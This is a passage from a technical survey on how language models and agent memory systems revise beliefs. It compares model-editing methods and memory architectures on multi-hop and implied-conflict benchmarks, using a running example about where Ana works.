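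| Ana works for Norvik | 90% | 31% | 99% |
| Norvik is in Lisbon | 0.05% | 17% | 99% |

Confidence in the belief about Ana's employer falls to 31% and then recovers. An agent that had deleted this belief to resolve the first contradiction would no longer have had it to update.

An exact calculation can be difficult because it may need a probability for every combination of beliefs, and thirty yes-or-no beliefs have more than a billion combinations. Simplifying assumptions about which facts depend on which can greatly reduce that number, but someone has to know those dependencies.

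### Comparing an edited model with a Bayesian one

For real facts, nobody knows exactly what probabilities a model should assign after seeing new evidence. Hase and colleagues' 2024 paper on the foundations of model editing lists twelve open problems, several of which concern this difficulty. If biologists discover a new species and report that it is a vertebrate, a model should adjust its probability that the animal is venomous, but even experts would disagree about how much. The effects of large changes are even harder to work out. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo samples would need some explanation, and nobody can list all the other consequences.

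Vague statements also make it harder to tell which beliefs must change. One editing dataset accepts only "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, while a Google search lists 13. Most tests also replace a true fact with a false one, which earlier work found easier than correcting a mistake. And a rational agent wouldn't work out every consequence of every update, because it needs time for other tasks.

To get exact targets, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from 100,000 Wikidata facts. Its ten relations form five pairs, and in each pair one property makes another more likely. For example, where people studied affects their occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship. For each fact, the researchers generated ten sentences, of which at least six gave the most probable answer. They added statements with "and", "or", "not", "is true" and "is false". A transformer with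 83 million weights, trained on this text, learned more than 90% of the facts.

The Bayesian model counts how often each answer $o$ appears. With $n_o$ for that count, subject $s$ and relation $r$, its probability is

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}.$$

For an occupation, it averages over the schools that the person may have attended:

$$p(\text{occupation} \mid s) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid s).$$

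Suppose Arthur attended one of two schools, and 60% of the first school's graduates become architects, compared with 5% of the second's. If new evidence lowers the probability that he attended the first school from 90% to 5%, the probability that he is an architect falls from 54.5% to 7.75%.

The researchers made 5,000 test cases. They edited a new fact into the transformer with LoRA, training a rank-one correction to the second matrix of its MLP layers, and gave the Bayesian model the same fact as strong evidence. The table shows how often the transformer's top answer matched the Bayesian model's.

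| Question | All edits: before (%) | All edits: after (%) | Related answer should change: before (%) | Related answer should change: after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Related fact, same subject | 93 | 76 | 97 | 1 |
| Same relation, another subject | 92 | 91 | 91 | 90 |

The edits almost always worked and hardly affected other subjects. But when an edit should have changed a related answer, it did so only 1% of the time. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have made politician her most likely occupation, but the model still rated Hollywood producer more likely.

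This standard is harsh, though. In the artificial world, a person's occupation depends only on their university. The researchers gave the Bayesian model that rule, but the transformer had to learn it from training text that also stated Grace's occupation directly. A sensible reader who didn't know the rule would probably still believe the stated occupation after learning that she had attended a different university.

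The tests of logic don't have this weakness. A coherent model would give a statement the same probability as the claim that the statement is true. The average gap between the two probabilities was 0.40 before editing and 0.52 after, so the model was already incoherent and editing made it somewhat worse. Hase and colleagues tested only one editing method, and they acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

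### Testing the facts that an edit implies

Most researchers test consequences that follow with certainty, because these have clear answers. Two sets of questions became standard. MQuAKE (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether edited models can answer questions that combine several facts. In early results, models could recall an edited fact but often failed when a question required a further step. RippleEdits (Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests how an edit affects related facts.

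*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) extends the approach by scoring edited models on question-and-answer pairs that come from logical rules. One such rule might be that anyone who works in a city also works in that city's country.

The difficulty of a two-step question depends partly on whether it uses an edited fact in the first step or the second. Suppose Ana is Ben's sister, and an edit changes the city where she works to Lisbon. "Where does Ben's sister work?" uses the edited fact second, so the answer is "Lisbon", the word that the edit inserted. "In which country is the city where Ana works?" uses it first, so the model has to get from Lisbon to "Portugal", a word that need not appear in the text used to train the edit.

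Shi (2026) found in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that, in a common version of MQuAKE, 241 of 300 test cases for one model were questions of the easier kind. Ordinary fine-tuning answered 81% to 89% of these correctly across the three models tested, which hides its weakness on the harder kind. The next table covers 213 questions per model in which the edited fact is the bridge. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

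| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

CaKE, a 2025 method, adds practice questions that another language model writes for each edit. Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, scored 63%, 49% and 56% on the RippleEdits questions of the same kind, compared with 29% to 31% for CaKE. AlphaEdit, which changes early MLP layers, scored 46% to 53% on the bridge questions from MQuAKE, but only 2% to 12% when the model had to work out the subject of the edited fact.

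These are the strongest of the recent results, but they come from a single-author preprint. Each edit had its own LoRA correction, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when edits accumulate. The scoring also counted an answer as correct even if the model got only one of two phrasings right.

Some other gains are hard to compare with these. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports an average score 9.4% higher than the best rival's on 200 MQuAKE cases with two to four steps. To pass, a model only had to give the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The researchers also gave every method the other facts in the chain that had to change, so the test measures how well a method applies those changes but not whether it can find them.

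### Why the second step can miss an edit

A transformer's layers run once each, in order. To name the country where Ana works without first writing down the city, the model must work out "Lisbon" in earlier layers and then look up Lisbon's country in later ones. Suppose that the lookup happens around layer 15. An edit that inserts "Lisbon" only at layer 20 can change the model's answer about Ana's city, but it comes too late for the country lookup to use.

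An edit can also be in too early a layer. Suppose that Norvik, Ana's employer, moved and an engineer stores its new city in layer 5, with "Norvik" as the key. The model will retrieve the new city if a question mentions Norvik. But if the question is about the city of Ana's employer, the model may not work out the name until layer 10, which is too late to use the edit in layer 5.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases by using ROME at different layers of GPT-J. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

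| Edited layer | Edited fact used first: alone | Edited fact used first: two-step question | Edited fact used second: alone | Edited fact used second: two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

When a two-step question used the edited fact in its first step, edits to early layers worked better. Edits to later layers did worse partly because they stopped working for reworded questions, as the "alone" column shows. That can't explain the last column, where the question used the fact in its second step. There, late edits did better even though the model recalled the fact itself less often.

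The researchers then put copies of each edit in six layers. The average score on two-step questions rose to 31.6%, from 16.1% for an edit in layer 5 alone. The whole gain came from questions that used the edited fact in the second step, where the score rose to 39.8%. On questions that used it in the first step, the score fell to 23.3%. The edits also spread to the wrong subjects. In a separate test, the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still preferred the correct answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. Some of the gain may not reflect reasoning, because a model that gives the edited answer almost everywhere will get many questions right just because that answer happens to be correct.

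Shi examined what the second step uses by replacing activations in an unedited Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the activation at the end of a phrase like "the city where Ana works" with the model's own representation of the right city helped in layers 2 to 10 but failed in late layers. The second step kept using the phrase until about layer 24 of 28.

Although the model could state the new fact after fine-tuning, the activation at the bridge still resembled the old answer more than the new one in 62% of questions at layer 24. Replacing that activation with the representation of the new answer raised accuracy on one form of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. The second step could evidently still work, but fine-tuning hadn't produced the right input for it.

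LEGIBLE adds this input to the training target. If $h_t$ is the edited model's activation at layer $t$ for the phrase "the city where Ana works", and $e_t$ is the original model's activation for "Lisbon" in "This is about Lisbon", the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}.$$

Another term keeps the corresponding activations for a few other subjects unchanged. If Norvik moved and Ben is one of those subjects, the term would preserve a false belief about him, as EWC can.

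Letting the model write out its steps should avoid much of the problem. Once it has written "Ana works in Lisbon", "Lisbon" is in the text, where every layer can use it. In Shi's experiments, the models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts and 86% to 91% of the second facts. If errors in the two steps were independent, a model that wrote out the first step would answer roughly 83% to 91% of the questions correctly. This is only an estimate from the separate scores, and it assumes that the model detects that a first step is needed.

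### Does a network have a set of beliefs?

Doyle's system, AGM and Bayesian theory all assume an agent with one set of beliefs. Hase and colleagues consider the possibility that a language model has no such set, since it learned from many people's writing and may imitate different authors in different contexts. An edit about Ana might then change the model's output when it imitates one kind of author but not another. A model could also be more like a database, which stores whatever people put into it, consistent or not.

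Even if a model has beliefs, its training may not have taught it to revise them. Pre-training rewards it for predicting a fixed body of text, and a few more steps of the same training may not count as revising its beliefs. Hase and colleagues mention some contrary evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in 2024 that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, which is part of what a rational agent would do.

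It isn't clear where to read a model's confidence. A model can give the answer "Lisbon" a probability of 80%, or it can give a probability of 100% to the sentence "Lisbon, I am 80% sure". An edit that changes the probability of the answer may not change the confidence the model states in words.

Experiments on how models weigh evidence give the objection some support. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested models on pairs of findings that matched except that one supported a claim and the other contradicted it. It checked whether seeing both findings changed a model's odds by the product of the changes each produced alone. For Qwen3 without extended reasoning, the typical discrepancy was 7.54 decibans, a factor of about 5.7 in the odds. Further training reduced the discrepancy.

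Looking inside the model doesn't answer the question either. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes probes that read a model's beliefs about a user's flight preferences before and after new evidence. The researchers write that the probes can't show whether these beliefs help cause the model's predictions.

The objection is strong against any test that expects perfect coherence. AGM assumes that an agent believes every consequence of its beliefs, but Shi's unedited models could combine two of their own facts only about half the time. A failure after an edit may therefore be unrelated to the edit. But if a model tells a user that Ana works in Lisbon and then that she works in Norway, at least one of those answers is wrong, whether or not the model has beliefs in any deeper sense.

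A weaker standard can account for how coherent a model was beforehand. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) treats a belief as structured if the model answers both the question itself and questions about neighbouring facts consistently. By that test, a model might have a structured belief about a famous company's location but only an isolated association for Ana's. Shi similarly counts only the two-step questions that a model could answer with its original facts, and measures how many the model can still answer after one of those facts has changed. Models could still answer 32% to 38% of these questions after edits with CaKE, and 68% to 81% with LEGIBLE. The models had made the same kind of inference before the edit, so a general lack of coherence can't explain why so many inferences failed with CaKE.

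## Finding the conflicting entry in a separate memory

Many problems with correcting a belief arise because facts share weights. A system can instead store each fact as a separate entry and replace it without changing the others. Localisation then means finding the entry that new evidence contradicts. Doyle's truth maintenance system followed recorded justifications to find such entries, but most current systems don't record justifications. They look for entries that resemble the new information, then check whether any conflict with it.

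### How GRACE stores corrections

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) developed an early method of this kind, GRACE, in *Aging with GRACE*. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and attaches a list of corrections to one layer. Each entry has three parts:

- The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model made the mistake.
- The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output. GRACE trains it with 100 steps of gradient descent so that the model gives the corrected answer.
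- The radius sets how close another activation must be to the key for the entry to apply.

For an incoming activation $h$, GRACE finds the nearest key $k_i$, with value $v_i$ and radius $\epsilon_i$. If $f$ is the original layer, the output is

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \lVert h - k_i \rVert < \epsilon_i, \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In models that generate text, the value replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

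When a new correction arrives, GRACE measures the distance $d$ from its activation to the nearest key. New entries start with a radius of $\epsilon_0$. There are three possibilities:

1. If $d$ is greater than $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_0$, the regions around the two keys can't overlap, and GRACE adds a new entry.
2. If the keys are closer and the answers are the same, GRACE widens the old entry's radius and adds nothing.
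3. If the keys are closer and the answers differ, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to $d/2$.

Suppose the list has an entry of radius 1 with the answer "Oslo" for the prompt "Ana works in". An engineer adds the answer "Lisbon" for "The city where Ana works is", whose key is 0.8 from the first. Both entries get a radius of 0.4, so the original prompt still produces "Oslo". A third wording, 0.7 from the old key on the side away from the new one, also used to produce "Oslo", but it now falls outside both regions, so the model answers it from its weights.

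GRACE has found the conflicting entry, but it treats the different answer as a sign of a different question. That would be right if the second correction were about Ben, but since it is about Ana, GRACE keeps an outdated answer. If the new correction uses exactly the same prompt as the old one, $d$ is 0 and the published rule gives both entries a radius of 0, so neither would ever apply unless the software handles this case separately.

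Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on real mistakes by existing models. After 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model, its F1 score was 0.96 on the corrected questions and had fallen from 0.72 to 0.69 on its original test. GRACE used only 137 entries for these corrections, so each entry covered several inputs on average.

### Reaching rephrased questions

In later tests on larger models, GRACE entries hardly ever applied to a reworded question. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B in *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), GRACE scored 0.93 on the edited questions but 0.08 on rephrased ones. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) compared GRACE with other methods on three models and three datasets, with 839 to 1,301 edits each. GRACE scored at most 0.09 on rephrased questions in Llama-2-7B and about 0.01 or less in Qwen3-8B, where it also failed on most of the original wordings.

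Both groups were promoting rival methods, but their results agree. With a larger starting radius, GRACE's entries would cover more rewordings but also more unrelated questions.

WISE replaces the list with a side memory, which is a copy $W'$ of the second matrix $W$ in one MLP layer. Training changes only the copy. For each question, a routing rule decides which matrix to use. If $a$ is the activation that enters the matrix, the rule calculates

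$$r = \lVert a\,(W' - W) \rVert,$$

which measures how much difference the copy would make to the layer's output. The model uses the copy if $r$ exceeds the smallest value recorded for any edited question, and the original matrix otherwise. During editing, an extra loss raises $r$ for edited questions and lowers it for unrelated ones.

With 1,000 edits, WISE scored 0.77 on the edited questions and 0.72 on rephrased ones, and its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. But the threshold is set by the edit with the lowest value. If three edits have values of 9, 12 and 15, the threshold is 9. Adding a fourth edit with a value of 5 would lower it to 5 for every question.

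The routing rule also determines only whether a question concerns some edit, not which one. All the edits share the side memory's weights, so correcting Ana's city a second time raises the original localisation problem again. WISE reduces interference by training groups of edits on different random subsets of the weights and then merging them, but this procedure does not identify which edit is out of date.

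ALOE keeps the edits separate. Li and colleagues distinguish the address of an edit, which determines where it applies, from the write, which determines what it changes. Each edit has an address $v_i$ and a write direction $u_i$, and ALOE adds

$$\sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i, \qquad g_i(h) = \phi\!\left(\alpha_i\left(v_i \cdot \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} - \tau_i\right)\right)$$

to the output of one MLP matrix. The gate $g_i$ lies between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The threshold $\tau_i$ and the steepness $\alpha_i$ determine when it opens, and the function $\phi$ sets very low values to exactly 0.

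The addressing is semantic because ALOE learns it from examples of what an edit should and shouldn't cover. For an edit to Ana's workplace, the gate should open for "In which city is Ana's office?" but stay closed for "Where was Ana born?" In a test with competing facts about the same subject, the learned addresses ranked the right edit first 85.8% of the time, compared with 31.2% for raw activations. This may help explain GRACE's poor results, since it uses raw activations as keys.

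In the full test, though, ALOE scored only 0.22 to 0.47 on rephrased questions. In one edited model, the gate for the relevant edit averaged 0.86 for the original wording and 0.06 for rewordings, so most rewordings didn't activate it. AlphaEdit, which changes ordinary weights, scored as high as 0.90 on rephrased questions, but in that case it also changed many unrelated answers. The comparison didn't include WISE.

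ALOE also doesn't decide between conflicting edits. If one edit places Ana in Oslo and another in Lisbon, it tries to satisfy both.

### Adding, updating and deleting text entries

An assistant that has to remember its users usually stores facts as text and puts the relevant entries into its prompt. This also allows a language model to compare old facts with new ones. Mem0, a commercial memory system that Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mem0*, works in three steps:

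1. A language model reads the latest exchange, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages, and extracts facts worth keeping.
2. For each fact, the system retrieves the ten most similar entries. It measures similarity between embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text.
3. The language model compares the fact with these entries and chooses an operation. It can add a new entry, update an existing one with further detail, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing.

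Suppose the memory contains "Ana works in Oslo", and the new fact is "Ana works in Lisbon". The sentences are nearly identical, so the search should find the old entry, and the model should delete it. If the new statement is false, or Ana works in both cities, the system has lost a true fact. A second version of Mem0, which stores facts as a graph, marks outdated relations as invalid instead of deleting them.

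Suppose Ana uses the assistant herself. One entry in its memory is "Rides tram 12 to the office each morning", and she writes, "I've signed a lease in Lisbon". The two sentences share no words. Embeddings can still match such sentences, but entries about flats, rent or Portugal may well be more similar to her message. If the tram entry isn't among the ten results, the model never compares it with the new fact. If it is, the model still has to infer that someone who has moved to Lisbon no longer takes a tram in Oslo, a city that neither sentence mentions. That inference could be wrong, since Ana may have rented a holiday flat.

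### Expiring old facts by date

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes another commercial system, which keeps outdated facts and gives them an end date. It stores each fact as a link between two entities, such as Ana and Oslo. Each link has four dates, which record when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system added it, and when the system stopped treating it as current.

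For each new fact, a language model looks for contradictions among related links. If it finds one, and the two facts overlap in time, Zep ends the old fact on the date when the new one began. Suppose Ana mentions on 10 March that she has worked in Lisbon since 1 March:

| Fact | True from | True until | Added | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana works in Oslo | 1 June 2021 | 1 March 2026 | 4 June 2021 | 10 March 2026 |
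| Ana works in Lisbon | 1 March 2026 | – | 10 March 2026 | – |

The system can now look up both where Ana works and where she worked in January. But the dates are right only if she moved. If "Oslo" was a typing error, the table wrongly records that she worked there for almost five years.

Zep always gives priority to newer information, so a false message can cause it to mark a true fact as expired, although the old link remains available. *MemTxn* (2026) describes a memory with a similar rule, and acknowledges that the rule doesn't establish which statement is true. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns against always preferring the newest fact, because some conflicts are corrections of mistakes and others involve facts that hold in different contexts.

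Dates don't help find the tram entry. Zep compares the new fact only with links that seem related to it, and a link between Ana and tram 12 may not seem related to a lease. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a broad scan for pairs of statements that might conflict, followed by a stricter check of each pair against the original texts. In its example, a change of destination may invalidate an itinerary, but a later discussion of train travel does not. Language models carry out both stages, so the method can still miss conflicts.

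### Single facts and chains of facts

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) independently tested several memory systems in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. One part of their benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, consists of long lists of numbered facts. Many facts appear twice, first in their true form and later in a false one. Under the instructions, a higher number means a newer fact, and the newest version counts. Some questions require one fact, while others require linking several, such as a question about where someone's spouse died. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for lists of about 262,000 tokens.

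| System | Single fact | Chain of facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, list in the prompt | 78 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini, list in the prompt | 45 | 5 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 48 | 3 |
| Mem0 | 18 | 2 |
| Zep | 7 | 3 |

The last three systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers. On single facts, both commercial memories did much worse than a keyword search of the original text. This may be partly because Hu and colleagues, to save money, gave Mem0 and Zep the text in pieces of 4,096 tokens, compared with 512 for the keyword search. A list of numbered facts is also unlike the conversations these products are meant for.

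Long lists cause much of the difficulty. With a list of 6,000 tokens, the reasoning model o4-mini answered 100% of the single-fact questions and 80% of the chains correctly. At 32,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 61% and 14%.

### Why chains fail

Song, Xing and colleagues found in *Contract Memory Compiler* (2026) that most failures on chains come from retrieval. Suppose Ana leaves Norvik for a firm called Tejo, and someone asks in which city her employer is based. The system now needs Tejo's address, but a search based on the question may find Ana's new job and miss the address, because the question doesn't mention Tejo.

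The system, called the Contract Memory Compiler (CMC), first finds the current facts by keeping the latest statement about each subject and relation. It then follows these facts for up to five steps from the names in the question, in this example from Ana to Tejo to Tejo's city. Finally, it gives the original statements to a language model, which writes the answer.

The researchers used Hu and colleagues' questions to compare this with two other ways of choosing statements. In one, they followed the old facts, from Ana to Norvik to Oslo, and only then replaced outdated values. This gives the model Ana's new employer but her old employer's address. The other was a keyword search over the current facts. The same model wrote the answers each time.

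| How the system chose the statements | Single fact (%) | Chain of facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed current facts (CMC) | 97.25 | 78.25 |
| Followed old facts, then updated them | 97.25 | 21.50 |
| Keyword search over current facts | 97.50 | 20.75 |

The model received current extracted facts in all three cases, so the large differences on chain questions come from which statements it received. It answered 233 chain questions correctly with CMC's statements but not with those from the keyword search. In 218 of these, the keyword search had missed at least one statement that CMC supplied. A search with embeddings did somewhat better than the keyword search, at 33.25%, but had the same weakness.

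The researchers built the system they tested, and the test suits it because the newest statement is always the right one. But *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar gap for a different memory system. That system scored 100% on single facts with both shorter lists, but 28% on chains at 6,000 tokens and 17% at 32,000.

Systems also make some errors when comparing facts on these lists, even though the newest fact has the highest number. The same paper cites work by Reddy and Challaram in which a fixed rule of taking the highest number was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than a language model's judgement. Such a rule works only if the system already knows which statements concern the same fact, so it wouldn't connect Ana's lease with her tram.

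### When the model misses an implied conflict

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests conflicts like the one between the lease and the tram. It has 400 scenarios in which a later statement makes an earlier one out of date without openly contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. Each scenario has three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one assumes that it does, and one mentions neither fact but depends on the current situation, such as a request for a commuting plan.

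| System | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, history in the prompt | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4, history in the prompt | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, history in the prompt | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 6.0 |

The three memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, and only LightMem clearly did better than the model alone. The model alone had an advantage, though, because Chao and colleagues always kept the two relevant conversations when they shortened the history to fit its prompt.

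When both statements concerned the same attribute, such as the user's home city, Gemini's answers recognised the change in 92% of cases if the question asked directly, but challenged the old fact in only 30% if the question assumed it. When a change in one attribute affected another, as a broken leg affects cycling, these figures fell to 69% and 14%.

Chao and colleagues checked how LightMem handled the new statement when it arrived. The system retrieved three entries for comparison, and these included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, which made the comparison, marked only 3.3% of those retrieved outdated entries for an update. It is an old, small model, so a stronger one might do better at this step.

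Some of the expected answers are open to dispute. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions finding a scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by the dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday. A system might reasonably keep the old entry and ask whether the user has moved.

Chao and colleagues also built a memory called CUPMem, which sorts entries into categories and looks for conflicts in every category that a change might affect. After a change of home, it would check entries about commuting, so it could find the entry about Ana's tram even if its wording barely resembled her message. A language model then decides whether to keep each entry, replace it, or mark it as outdated or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0% overall.

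The categories are a rough substitute for Doyle's justifications, because they connect facts that may depend on each other. However, the result comes from the researchers' own benchmark, and the improvement was uneven. On questions that mentioned neither fact, CUPMem scored 32% for conflicts within one attribute and 43% for conflicts between attributes, while Gemini scored 71% and 55%.

Results from conversations with more explicit updates also suggest that memory systems often leave old entries unchanged. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) designed *HaluMem* to score the extraction, updating and use of memories separately, and found that errors build up in the first two stages and carry over into the answers. *MemReader* (2026) reports that, on one HaluMem dataset, Zep made 47.3% of the required updates correctly, made 0.4% incorrectly and missed 52.3%. These scores need some caution because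 a company that develops a competing memory system helped create HaluMem, and *MemReader* presents rival models. The scores also don't show whether Zep failed to find the old entry or found it but did not detect the conflict.

### Does the model ignore the corrected entry?

A system can have the right entry in its prompt and still answer from its weights, but this seems to be rare for questions about single facts. The newer facts in MemoryAgentBench are false, so a model that relied on its weights would often give the older, true answer and be marked wrong. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the model answered about 97% of the single-fact questions correctly when it received the current facts.

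The instructions may have contributed to this, since they told the model that the newest facts counted. The prompt in *MoM* (2026) for the same questions goes further, stating that memory overrides world knowledge. An assistant without such instructions might rely on its weights more often.

The evidence is less clear for chains. With the same statements from CMC, Qwen3.5-4B answered 76.5% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.0%. Llama may be worse at combining facts, or it may fall back on what it learned in training partway through a chain. Researchers could test this by replacing the real names with invented ones, which the models learned nothing about in training. If Llama then did as well as Qwen, what it learned in training would be the likely cause of its lower score.

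The weights can also mask an error in the memory. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) points out that a model may answer correctly even when the stored entry is wrong. For example, if a memory placed Lisbon in Spain, a model could still say from its training that Ana works in Portugal, and the false entry would remain in the memory.
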